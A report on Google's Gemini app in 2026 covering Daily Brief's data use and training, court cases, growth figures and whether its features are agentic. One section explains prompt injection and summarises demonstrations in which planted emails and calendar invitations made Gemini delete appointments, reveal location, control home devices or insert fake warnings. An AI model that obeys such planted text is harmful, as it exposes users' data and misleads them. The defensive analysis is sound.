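In April, Google promised in *Here’s how we built Gmail to keep your data secure and private* (2026) that it does not train Gemini on personal emails. The promise covers Gemini features inside Gmail, such as summaries of long emails. According to Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*, however, Google may use Workspace data for training when people share it with the Gemini app for Personal Intelligence.

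According to Google's page on connected apps, Google trains its models on the user's prompts, Gemini's answers, and the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini produces from the user's inbox, calendar and files while helping the user. Google does not train its models directly on those sources, but if an email is short or particularly relevant, "the summary may just be the email".

If Dana summarises the dentist's email with the tool inside Gmail, Google promises not to keep the email or train on it. If Dana chats about the email in the Gemini app, the excerpt that Gemini uses may well be the whole message, which is only a line or two long. Google could then train on the dentist's words without training "directly" on the inbox.

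| Data | How long Google keeps it | Does Google train on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Original emails and calendar entries | Until the user deletes them | Not directly |
| Prompts, answers, and excerpts or summaries of mail | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Yes, with Keep Activity on |
| Chats that human reviewers have seen | Up to three years, even if the user deletes them | Yes |
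| Temporary chats | 72 hours | No |
| New chats with Keep Activity off | 72 hours | Only if the user sends feedback |
| Gemini Live audio, video and shared screens | With other activity | Not by default, but Google does train on the transcripts |

Human reviewers at Google, including outside contractors, read a sample of chats to judge whether the answers were poor or harmful, and the sample can contain excerpts from mail. The reviewers normally don't see the inbox itself, but they may see parts of it if the user has sent feedback or Google is investigating abuse.

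Google separates chats from the user's account before contractors see them. Before training, it takes steps to remove personal information or applies methods such as differential privacy, which adds random noise so that one person's data has little effect on the result. These measures protect users, but a message's contents can still identify people. Removing Dana's account name from an email doesn't help much if the email names Dana, the dentist and the street.

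If Dana deletes the dentist's email from Gmail, any excerpt in Gemini's activity stays until Dana deletes that too. A reviewed chat can stay for three years.

It is less clear how Google treats a brief that the user reads and closes. Google says that chatting about an item saves the chat to the user's activity, which suggests that reading alone may not add anything to it. But the privacy notice lists "personalised insights" among the data Google collects. It also counts feedback as saved activity, and pressing "Not helpful" is probably feedback.

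The main problem for a cautious user is that Workspace requires Keep Activity, so they cannot get the morning brief while keeping their new chats out of training. The only workaround, and a partial one, is to use temporary chats for anything sensitive.

Critics noticed a similar trade-off before Daily Brief came out. Ars Technica's *The hidden cost of Google's AI defaults and the illusion of choice* (2026) called Gemini's privacy choices "kind of a mess". NeuronFeed quotes Marie Potel of Fair Patterns, a start-up that detects manipulative design, who argued that Google's intentions don't matter if the design works against what users want to do. NeuronFeed also claims that turning off the setting wipes a user's past chats, but Google's October notice describes an effect only on future chats and treats deletion as a separate step.

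### Is it worth it?

An assistant needs information about a person to remind them of what they have forgotten. Josh Woodward made this case in Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* with a story about standing in line at a tyre shop without knowing his minivan's tyre size, which Gemini could look up. Google also already stores the user's Gmail, so letting Gemini read it doesn't give the mail to a new company, as connecting Gmail to ChatGPT would.

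Techlicious found the same story less reassuring. Gemini had also suggested all-weather tyres because of family road-trip photos and read the minivan's number plate from a picture. The writer questioned how useful this was and what it meant for privacy.

The objection is sound, because storing data is different from drawing conclusions from it. A repeated Thursday appointment, a pharmacy receipt and a search for side effects may each reveal little, but together they can reveal an illness. Google acknowledges that the data may concern race, religion and health, and that Gemini draws conclusions about a user's relationships and the "people in your world". If a user connects Photos, Gemini can combine their face with locations and times to work out where they have been.

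Those other people haven't agreed to let Gemini read their messages. If Sam writes to Dana about a hiking trip and mentions a divorce, Dana's settings determine what Gemini does with the message. Sam can't turn this off and probably doesn't know that Dana uses Daily Brief.

Google advises people not to connect apps that contain confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. This advice is close to useless for an inbox, because nearly everyone's mail contains something confidential and people can't control what others send them.

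Ion expected to decide eventually that the help was worth the data, but wrote in the review that the brief was a reminder of "how much of myself I have to give up". The brief's suggestion about learning to DJ made Ion only slightly keener to practise, but it did make Ion want to keep checking Gemini, which benefits Google whether or not Ion learns to DJ.

The Washington Post's *Google wants your emails and photos to ‘personalise’ its AI* (2026) advised readers in January that Personal Intelligence was worth experimenting with. The Blaze's reviewer found Daily Brief equally creepy and cool. PC Gamer's *Google isn't scanning your Gmail to train Gemini* accepted Google's distinction between the inbox and summaries of it, but its writer still would not let any AI model go through personal data.

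Some people suspect that advertising will come next. After the I/O keynote, Android Authority's reviewer complained that too much of Google's AI seemed designed to make buying things easier. For now, Google doesn't use Gemini chats to choose ads, and it promises to tell users if this changes. It also doesn't use Workspace content for ads. But if someone adds a product to a Google basket from Gemini, Google saves the order data to Google Wallet and may use it for ads, depending on the person's settings. The worry is mostly about what Google might do later, and it's reasonable, because Google makes most of its money from advertising.

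The exchange seems most worthwhile for someone who already relies on Gmail to organize their life and often misses deadlines, and much less worthwhile for a lawyer or therapist who gets clients' messages at a personal address.

### Courts and regulators

The main US dispute is about Gemini in Gmail and predates Daily Brief. In *Thele v. Google*, a proposed class action from 2025, the plaintiffs claim that Google used to ask people to opt in to Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet, then turned it on for everyone by default. National Law Review says the class could be enormous because it would include US account holders whose messages Gemini tracked after the change. In January, Google replied that the plaintiffs had not alleged that it accessed their data or that they suffered harm, according to Law360's *Thele v. Google LLC*.

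Judge Noel Wise agreed with Google and dismissed the case on 7 July, according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). The complaint described what Gemini "could have" learned about people's money, health and jobs. Inside Class Actions concludes that plaintiffs must plausibly allege what an AI tool actually did. The judge ruled on whether the plaintiffs had shown an injury, which left open whether Google was allowed to turn the feature on by default.

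The judge let the plaintiffs amend their complaint, and they had done so by 18 August, according to MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026). The court seems not to have ruled on it by early December. Users have continued to complain about the default. In *Google's utterly evil Gemini spying on Gmail users*, Weinstein (2026) wrote in September that people kept telling him they had found Gemini in their Gmail and had never turned it on. These reports are anecdotal, and some of these people may have forgotten agreeing to it.

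A lawsuit over Daily Brief would probably go differently. The brief shows the user what Gemini has read, so a plaintiff could easily prove that it read something. But the plaintiff would have connected Workspace, which would make it hard to deny consent.

Someone like Sam might have a better argument. In 2013, when Google scanned Gmail for keywords, Judge Lucy Koh rejected the idea that people consent to this merely by writing to a Gmail user. She thought that theory would "eviscerate the rule against interception", according to *Google loses motion to dismiss gmail keyword scanning complaints*. She was deciding only whether the case could continue, and summarising an email at its recipient's request differs from scanning it for advertising. Still, her reasoning shows why Dana's consent may not cover Sam.

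There seems to be no comparable EU case about Gemini reading Gmail, and there are fewer grounds for one because Google does not offer Personal Intelligence in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Particle.news' *Google Rolls Out Gemini ‘Memories’ in Germany and the EEA* describes a limited Memory feature there that can't use Gmail, Photos or search history.

European law would make the full version harder to offer. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. Google's legal basis for using Gemini data to improve its models is "legitimate interests," which doesn't require consent but gives people a right to object. The Digital Markets Act also restricts how Google can combine data from its largest services without the user's consent.

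It's unclear whether Google has valid consent for even the limited Memory in the EU and UK. Google names consent as its legal basis there, yet it released the feature with the setting already on. Under the GDPR, users must take a clear action to consent, and the EU's top court ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box doesn't count. Google may have changed the default since, or it may ask for agreement at another point.

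Google has not explained why Daily Brief is available only in the United States. Simons suggests that privacy rules are the reason Tasks has not reached Europe, but this is a guess about a different product. Woodward has said only that he hopes Europe will be next. European privacy law also can't be the reason Canadians and Australians don't have Daily Brief. Google may be testing it in one market first.

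### Prompt injection

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it can't always distinguish between them. In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in an email or web page that the model mistakes for an instruction. For example, if a stranger's email asked for last year's tax return, the model might try to send it, where a person would ignore the request.

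Daily Brief is exposed to text from strangers because anyone who knows a user's address can send them an email or a calendar invitation. The app reads new mail for the brief, whether or not the user has opened it, and the model may process a stranger's text at the same time as private messages.

In August 2025, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair demonstrated that malicious calendar invitations and emails could make Gemini delete appointments, reveal a user's location and control lights and a boiler in a flat. They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical. They had told Google beforehand, and found that the defences it added could reduce the risks considerably. A month earlier, Marco Figueroa of Mozilla's AI bug-bounty programme had reported a simpler attack, in which an email could make Gemini include a fake security warning in its summary of the message.

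Both results are from 2025 and involve older models, and nobody seems to have published a successful attack on Daily Brief. But the second is uncomfortably close to what Daily Brief does, which is summarise emails for people who may not read the originals.

Google said in 2025 that it defends Gemini by training it on examples of attacks, filtering out suspicious text, instructing it to keep to the user's request, removing dangerous links and asking for confirmation before some actions. Google DeepMind's researchers also warned that a defence that works against known attacks can fail when attackers adapt to it. In its current privacy notice, Google still tells users to supervise Gemini closely because it may make purchases or share data unexpectedly, a warning that covers ordinary mistakes as well as attacks.

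No filter catches every attack, so what the model can do after one succeeds also matters. Suppose a stranger's email makes Gemini treat forwarding a tax return as Dana's request. An agent with permission to send mail could forward it before Dana woke up. According to Google, Daily Brief takes such actions only when Dana taps a button, so the worst result might be a strange draft that Dana deletes.

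The tap does not protect Dana from a false statement. If the brief includes a false warning that the bank has frozen Dana's account, with a number to call, Dana may call it. The item's "More" menu should show that the warning came from a stranger's email, not from the bank. But Dana has to check it, and people who have had accurate briefs for months will probably check less often.

Confirmation can become a habit in the same way. For actions in the app, Google lets users choose "Don't allow", "Allow once", "Allow for this chat" or "Always allow". "Always allow" saves the most time, but it removes the check that would stop an attack the filters missed.

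## What the growth figures measure

Privacy worries do not seem to have slowed the app's growth. The number of users grew 2.25-fold. At I/O in May 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced two separate increases of about sevenfold, which are easy to mistake for user growth.

### Two sevenfold increases

The table shows the three figures that Pichai (2026) gave in *I/O 2026*.

| What Google counted | May 2025 | May 2026 | Growth |
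|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users of the Gemini app | 400 million | Over 900 million | 2.25 times |
| Daily requests to the Gemini app | Not given | Not given | Over 7 times |
| Tokens processed per month, all Google products | About 480 trillion | Over 3.2 quadrillion | About 6.7 times |

A monthly user is someone who used the app at least once in a month. A request is one message to the assistant, so a question and two follow-ups make three requests. Google did not define either term in the speech, so these definitions follow the usual meanings.

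Google's total for tokens, the small units of data that models process, provides little information about the Gemini app, although Pichai called tokens a "great proxy" for how widely people are adopting AI. The total covers all of Google's products and apparently also the outside companies that pay to use its models. Those companies were using about 19 billion tokens a minute, or roughly 820 trillion a month, which is a quarter of the total.

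Token counts also rise when models do more work on each question. A model that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before a 100-token answer uses 21 times as many tokens as one that writes only the answer, though the user has asked just one question. The total had grown even faster the year before, by about 49 times.

### More requests from each user

Growth in requests is more informative because it concerns the app itself. Requests grew sevenfold and monthly users 2.25-fold, so requests per monthly user rose about threefold (7 ÷ 2.25 ≈ 3.1).

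That could mean people used the app on more days, or that they sent more requests on the days they used it. In July, Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that daily users had tripled in a year. Dividing the sevenfold growth in requests by the threefold growth in daily users suggests that the average daily user was sending about 2.3 times as many requests as a year earlier.

This estimate is rough. If "over seven times" means anything from 7 to 7.9 and "tripling" anything from 2.8 to 3.3, the true figure could be between 2.1 and 2.8. The two figures also cover different 12-month periods, one ending in May and the other in July. An average can also rise because of a small group of heavy users, or because people are doing tasks that take many attempts, such as generating images. According to Google, the app was generating more than 150 million images a day by August.

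People also seem to be using the app more often. Google has rarely published daily user numbers, but it had to reveal some in an antitrust case. 9to5Google's *Gemini has 350 million monthly users, Google reveals in court hearing* (2025) describes a slide showing 35 million daily and 350 million monthly users in March 2025. The app had 9 million daily and 90 million monthly users in October 2024, according to figures from the same hearing. On both dates, a tenth of monthly users used the app on a given day.

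If that was still true in July 2025, when Google reported 450 million monthly users, the app had about 45 million daily users then. Tripling that gives a guess of 135 million daily users in July 2026, or 14% of the 950 million monthly users.

### From 90 million to a billion

| Date | Monthly users | Where the figure appeared |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 90 million | Court hearing |
| March 2025 | 350 million | Court hearing |
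| May 2025 | 400 million | I/O |
| July 2025 | 450 million | Earnings call |
| October 2025 | Over 650 million | Earnings call |
| February 2026 | Over 750 million | Earnings call |
| 19 May 2026 | Over 900 million | I/O |
| 22 July 2026 | 950 million | Earnings call |
| 11 August 2026 | Over 1 billion | Google blog post |
| 28 October 2026 | Over 1 billion | Earnings presentation |

The October 2025 figure is in Li's *Gemini app hits 650+ million monthly users as Google/YouTube reports 300M subscribers* (2025), and the February one is in Pichai's *Q4 earnings call* (2026). Google gave no count in April 2026.

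The app's apparent gain of 50 million users in the 20 days before 11 August was probably not a real surge. Google tends to announce round numbers, and the July count may have covered an earlier period.

Google gave the same figure in October, so the growth since August is unknown. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reported "1 billion users" without giving a time period, but the earnings presentation specified monthly active users, according to Rijo. Google seems to have published no higher count by early December.

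### What Google has not disclosed

Search Engine Journal (2026) pointed out that when Google announced a billion monthly users, it did not explain how it measured that figure, over what period, or who qualifies as a monthly user. The count excludes people who see AI answers only in Google Search.

The most important unknown is whether the count includes Android users who use only the power-button overlay. Google has been replacing Google Assistant with Gemini on Android phones, so someone who has set timers by voice for years could become a Gemini user without choosing to. Li thought the 650 million "should just be for the standalone Gemini app", but that was an inference, and it is not clear whether the overlay is part of the app or a separate integration.

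This could affect many people. Google reported more than 100 million active users on iPhones and iPads, where people generally have to install Gemini themselves. That leaves most of the billion on Android, the web and Macs, and Google does not say how many use each.

Google also gives no figures for retention, the share of users who keep coming back. If 300 million people stopped using the app in a month and 300 million others tried it for the first time, the monthly count would stay the same. Pichai reported "significantly higher engagement per user" in February but gave no number.

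Google also doesn't say how many people pay for its AI plans. In April, Pichai (2026) said in the *Q1 2026 earnings call* that the consumer plans had had their strongest quarter, mainly because of the Gemini app. The only total he gave was 350 million paid subscriptions across the company, most of them probably for YouTube or extra storage. Even a count of AI subscribers would be hard to interpret, since some people may buy the plans for the storage.

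The share of users who pay is easier to assess for Google's rivals. OpenAI had 50 million paying subscribers in February, according to *ChatGPT reaches 900M weekly active users* (Malik, 2026). That was about one for every 18 weekly users. For Anthropic's Claude, the research firm Sensor Tower estimated that 13% of users pay, as Fortune reported in *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (2026).

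### Comparison with ChatGPT

By late September, OpenAI was citing 1.2 billion weekly users of its products, compared with Google's count of one billion monthly Gemini users. The different periods make OpenAI's lead look smaller than it is.

A monthly user count cannot be lower than a weekly count from the same month. If 100 people use an assistant every week and another 40 use it once a month, the monthly count is 140, but only about 109 people use it in a typical week. OpenAI cited "our collective 1.2B weekly users", so its monthly total must be at least 1.2 billion and is probably higher. The weekly figure may include products other than ChatGPT.

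The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares the apps more fairly by using Sensor Tower's estimates for May 2026, which apply one method to every app. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had about 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million.

Sensor Tower's estimate for Gemini is about a quarter below the 900 million Google announced that month. Google has better data about its own product, but it chooses what to count. The gap may exist because Sensor Tower misses people who open Gemini with the Android power button, though neither company has confirmed this.

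Fortune reports Sensor Tower's market shares for the end of May as 46.4% for ChatGPT and 27.7% for Gemini. These seem to be derived from the same monthly user estimates, because each share is close to the app's monthly users divided by about 2.4 billion. That total would count someone twice if they used both apps.

It is hard to tell whether Gemini has been catching up with ChatGPT, because the answer depends on whose count of Gemini users is used. In March 2025, Google estimated that ChatGPT had about 600 million monthly users, according to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Has 350 Million Monthly Users, Reveals Court Hearing* (2025). That was 1.7 times Google's own count for Gemini. Sensor Tower's ratio for May 2026 is also 1.7, but the ratio falls to about 1.2 if Google's count of Gemini users for that month is used instead. Gemini did grow faster for at least part of the period. Sensor Tower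 estimated that Gemini's monthly users rose 30% between August and November 2025, against about 6% for ChatGPT, according to ICAI's *Gemini’s monthly active user base grew 5 × faster than ChatGPT*.

The measurement firm Comscore found a much larger shift in the United States. Gemini's share of the prompts Americans sent to seven AI assistants rose from 17% in January 2026 to 30% in June, Rijo reports, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. Someone who sends 100 prompts a day counts 100 times as much in these figures as someone who sends one, so Gemini could gain share by attracting a small number of heavy users.

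Comscore did not disclose the size of its panel or a margin of error for these shares. In a simple random sample of 1,000 prompts, the margin on a 30% share would be about three percentage points. The actual margin would be wider because many of the prompts come from the same people. A 13-point rise is probably too large to be chance unless the panel was very small, and MediaPost's *Comscore Launches Human-Powered AI Practice, Draws From Massive Opt-In Panel* (2026) suggests that it was not. The greater concern is that people chose to join the panel, and those who let a company track their AI use may not be typical. A margin of error does not measure that bias.

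### Did the redesign bring in users?

The redesign cannot have caused the growth that Google announced at I/O, because that growth happened before the new app came out. Much of the rise in requests had come by October 2025, when Pichai said that the app's queries had tripled since the second quarter of that year (LatestLY, 2025).

New models and image tools are more likely causes. Google credited its image generator, Nano Banana, with bringing in 23 million new users by September 2025. But the app gained about 200 million users between July and October, so there must have been other reasons too. Pichai linked the higher engagement he reported in February to the release of Gemini 3.

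The Gemini app kept growing after its May 2026 redesign, but apparently no faster than before. It gained about 150 million monthly users between early February and the redesign, or roughly 44 million a month, and about 100 million between the redesign and 11 August, or roughly 36 million a month. The counts are rounded, so the small slowdown may not be real.

The redesign may still have had an effect, since growth might have slowed more without it. Google also released new models the same day, which makes the redesign's effect harder to isolate. By July, after the launch of Omni, 40% more people were making videos in the app each day. Some of them may have joined to make videos, while others were probably already using the app.

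Google could have separated these effects by keeping the old design for a random group of users and comparing how often each group came back. It may well have done this, but it has published no such result.

In the transcript, Pichai gives the user figures and then says that "users love new agentic features like Daily Brief". He does not credit Daily Brief with the app's growth, though some news reports in July said he did. The feature could hardly have brought in many of the 50 million users the app gained between May and July, because only paying subscribers in the United States could use it then.

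## Whether the new app is "agentic"

Google described Daily Brief as agentic from the start. At I/O, Pichai announced an "agentic Gemini era" and called Daily Brief an "out-of-the-box agent". He did not define "agent", and whether the new app is agentic depends largely on the definition.

### What Google meant

Pichai was talking about much more than the Gemini app. He said Google had offered agents to developers and businesses for some time and now wanted to bring them to consumers. His examples included agents that search the web around the clock, an agent in Google's video tool Flow, and a version of Antigravity in which developers can manage groups of agents. Some of these were months from release, so part of the "era" he described was still only planned.

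In its launch post, Google's app team described Spark as a shift from an assistant that answers questions to a partner that does work for the user. It also called Daily Brief an agent and an "entry point into the world of AI agents". The Next Web's *Gemini gets a morning routine, a new look, and an AI agent* (2026) called Spark an agent but Daily Brief a digest.

### Two definitions and five tests

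*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a software system that includes at least one AI model, operates in an environment and takes actions there. Its examples of actions include fetching information from a website. By this definition, a chatbot that searches the web before it answers is already an agent.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter criteria because it was designed to study 30 products in depth. To qualify, a product had to work with little supervision and make at least three tool calls (uses of other software) without step-by-step instructions. It also had to adapt to new tasks and have write access, meaning it could change things on a computer as well as read them. The researchers found that Gemini's chat carried out one set of actions and then waited for the next prompt. Their information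 ends in December 2025, before Spark existed.

Feng and colleagues also distinguish agency from autonomy. Agency is roughly what a system can do, and autonomy is how far its developers designed it to work without the user. A program that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy.

These definitions suggest five tests for an agentic feature: whether it starts without a prompt, chooses its own steps, uses tools, changes something outside the chat, and continues while the user is away.

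| Part of the app | Starts without a prompt? | Chooses its own steps? | Uses tools? | Changes something outside the chat? | Continues while the user is away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New look | No, it only affects the display | No, designers set the rules | No | No | No |
| Model-made layouts | No, they answer a question | Partly: the model picks the format | Sometimes, such as web search | No, the result stays in the chat | No, the work ends with the answer |
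| Gemini Live | No, the user taps a button | Partly: it decides how to answer each request | Yes, such as Gmail search | Yes, since August it can archive or delete mail | Only by passing a job to Spark |
| Daily Brief | Yes, every morning | Partly: Google sets the job and Gemini ranks the items | Yes, it reads mail and the calendar | Not until the user taps a button | Yes, but it stops once the brief is ready |
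| Gemini Spark | Yes, once the user has set a schedule or trigger | Yes, it plans the task | Yes, including browsers and other companies' services | Yes, such as calendar events and files | Yes, on Google's computers |

Neural Expressive is not agentic in any useful sense. Gemini Live does better than Daily Brief on the most important test, because a user can delete an email with it by voice. Yet Google launched Daily Brief as the agent and Live as part of a redesign.

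### The hard case

Daily Brief can start without instructions once the right settings are on, whereas Spark needs someone to describe a job first. Daily Brief also compares several sources and suggests what to do next.

This is enough to make Daily Brief an agent under Feng and colleagues' broad definition. But it would fail at least two of the index's requirements because it does one narrow job and changes nothing on its own. It resembles the calculator program, with considerable freedom over when it runs and what it reads but very little power to act.

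The buttons complicate this slightly. If Dana taps one to draft a reply to the dentist, Gemini creates a draft in Gmail. But Gemini only suggested the request, and Dana made it by tapping the button, much as if she had typed "draft a reply" in the chat.

### How Spark differs

Spark runs on virtual machines, which are simulated computers in Google's data centres, so it can keep working after the user closes their laptop. At launch it combined Gemini 3.5 with the Antigravity harness, the software that lets the model use tools and keep track of a long job.

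Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* describes three building blocks. A task is the goal, such as planning a business trip. A schedule starts a task at a set time or when something happens, such as a flight delay. A skill is a set of reusable instructions for a particular kind of work. Up to 15 tasks can run at once, and a schedule does not run if it comes due while 15 tasks are already running.

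Spark can accept invitations, cancel events, forward emails, and rename or delete files in Google Drive. It can also use websites through either Chrome on the user's computer or a remote browser hosted by Google. In Chrome, it can access sites where the user is signed in. The remote browser works even when the user's device is off, but the task stops if a website requires a sign-in.

Google says it designed Spark to ask before it sends messages, makes purchases, changes the user's data or submits web forms. The company does not guarantee that these safeguards will catch everything.

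Suppose Dana tells Spark to find a new time whenever an appointment clashes with a meeting. When her dentist's appointment overlaps with the budget meeting, Spark could look for a free hour, choose Thursday morning and draft an email to the dentist. It should then show Dana the email and wait for her approval. If the dentist agrees, Spark could move the calendar entry, perhaps after asking her again. Daily Brief would only tell her about the clash.

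The confirmations limit how much Spark can finish alone. *Introducing Gemini Spark*, Google's Australian launch post, advertises work that gets done "even while you're sleeping". But if Spark finishes the email at two in the morning, the email should stay unsent until Dana wakes up. Google could let Spark send it without asking, but then a mistake would reach the dentist before Dana saw it.

Spark gained most of its connections over the summer. Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026) lists Canva, Instacart and OpenTable on 1 July, followed by Dropbox and Zillow on 7 July. Since late June, users have also been able to add services themselves through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to other software. Google began Spark's July expansion on the 14th, ten days before Sharma reported it.

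### An entry point, or an inflated summary?

Google has a reasonable case for calling Daily Brief an entry point. People have to learn what they can safely delegate, and Feng and colleagues expect a learning curve with agents that share or lead the work. A morning digest lets people practise with little risk. If Gemini misunderstands an email from a child's school, the parent sees a silly suggestion and ignores it. After a month, the parent has some idea of which messages Gemini handles badly, before Gemini can send any.

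The next step is also small, because someone who gets the brief has already connected their mail and calendar. In Joshi's example, a parent asks Live about the day and hears that school newsletters and sports schedules are waiting in the inbox. The parent then asks for calendar events with driving times, and Gemini passes the job to Spark.

For most of 2026, however, many Daily Brief users could not take that step. Free users in the United States, for example, had the brief for about ten weeks before they got the agent. Google may have seen the brief partly as a reason to upgrade. It seems to have published no figures on how many people go from reading briefs to delegating tasks, so the entry-point argument is plausible but untested.

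Using the brief may also lead people to trust Gemini with tasks that the brief doesn't test. A month of accurate digests wouldn't show whether Gemini would choose the right recipient for a confidential file. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, notes that people may rely too much on AI even at the lowest level of autonomy.

Critics can object to the label "agentic" because Daily Brief is still a summary, even if it runs on a schedule. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, the help page for an earlier agent, suggests a 7 am job that summarises unread mail, creates tasks for anything that needs a follow-up and archives unimportant messages. Daily Brief does much the same reading but leaves the user to create the tasks and archive the messages.

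The word "agent" is useful if people can take it as a warning that software may spend their money or write to their boss. If it also covers a digest that can do neither, they have to find out separately whether a product can do these things. Google also benefits from the broad label because it can present a popular digest as evidence that people want agents.

The objection is stronger. Daily Brief meets a published definition of "agentic", so Google's label isn't false, but "proactive digest" would describe it better. The entry-point argument doesn't depend on the label, because a digest can prepare people for agents even if it isn't an agent itself.

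### How much control the user needs

Feng and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy based on the user's role. Each level needs a different kind of control. The examples in the last column are approximate because one feature can work at several levels.

| Level | User's role | Control the user needs | Nearest example in the Gemini app |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator, who plans and directs the work | The agent acts only when the user asks or approves | Suggested replies in Daily Brief |
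| 2 | Collaborator, who shares the work | The user can edit the plan and take over at any time | Spark filling a shopping basket in a browser |
| 3 | Consultant, who gives advice and preferences | The user can pause the work and ask for changes | Deep Research |
| 4 | Approver, who settles problems and risky steps | The user can choose which actions need approval | Spark writing an email and waiting for permission |
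| 5 | Observer, who only watches | The user has an activity log and an emergency off switch | A Spark schedule that needs no approval comes close |

The levels don't measure how capable an agent is. Google could move Spark up a level by removing a confirmation, without changing its model or tools. A user can do something similar by choosing "Always allow". *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the same five levels and concludes that higher levels need stricter controls.

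Users can start approving actions out of habit, which Feng and colleagues call "meaningless rubber stamping". It would help if the agent asked only about actions that are costly or hard to undo, but it can misjudge which ones those are.

A more basic weakness of an off switch is that someone has to be there to press it. Google warns that users may be unable to stop an unintended action if a schedule runs while they are offline. It also describes active supervision as the most important protection, which is hard to follow with a product sold as working around the clock. For overnight jobs, a limit set in advance, such as a rule against deleting anything, would probably protect Dana better than an off switch.

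Users also need to know when they are starting an agent. Staufer and colleagues point out that one chat window can now handle both harmless questions and actions on the web, so people may not realise that a request will have real consequences. The "Chat" and "Task" buttons that Google added in October help with this. Li (2026) reported in *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app* that they appear just above the prompt box, so the user chooses before typing.

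But Google has also been removing that choice elsewhere. According to Joshi, an advantage of Live is that users never have to work out which tool a job needs. In *Google could let Gemini punt tasks to Spark*, Mehta (2026) found unfinished versions of a similar handover in the main chat and the Android overlay. Removing the choice is more convenient, but it makes the confirmation before each risky step much more important.

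Outsiders have little evidence about how well such safeguards work. Staufer and colleagues studied 30 agents and found that developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of them.

### What is known about actual use

According to Rijo, Pichai said on 28 October that people were using the Gemini app "to do things, including complex, multi-step agentic queries". He gave no number. The phrase could cover Spark booking a table or the app writing a long research report, which changes nothing outside the chat.

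Only paying subscribers could use Spark when he said this, so most of the app's billion monthly users could not have tried it. Google has since made the agent free in many countries, but too recently for much evidence to have appeared. The sevenfold rise in daily requests isn't evidence either, because it came before Spark's public release.

App automation, in which Gemini operates an Android app by reading the screen, tapping and typing, could bring agents to more people. It can in principle work with any app, including those whose companies offer no MCP connection, but it may fail when a button moves. Google announced an early version in February 2026 for Samsung's Galaxy S26 and some Pixel 10 phones, covering a small selection of food-delivery, grocery and ride-hailing apps. App automation passes the test of changing something outside the chat, since a mistaken order can result in the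 wrong food being delivered. Google seems to have published no figures on how many people use it.

At I/O, Google also promised Android Halo, a part of the phone's screen that would show what agents such as Spark are doing. That would make agents easier to supervise, but it would not show how often they succeed.

Even a count of agentic queries would be hard to interpret. Suppose people ask Spark for 100 restaurant bookings. It completes 50 after a single confirmation, needs someone to take over the browser for 30, and abandons 20. Google could truthfully report 100 agentic queries, 80 bookings, or 50 bookings made with almost no help. Google appears to have published none of these figures for Spark, nor its number of monthly users or how often they refuse a confirmation. The refusal rate would be especially useful, because each refusal may be a mistake that a person caught.
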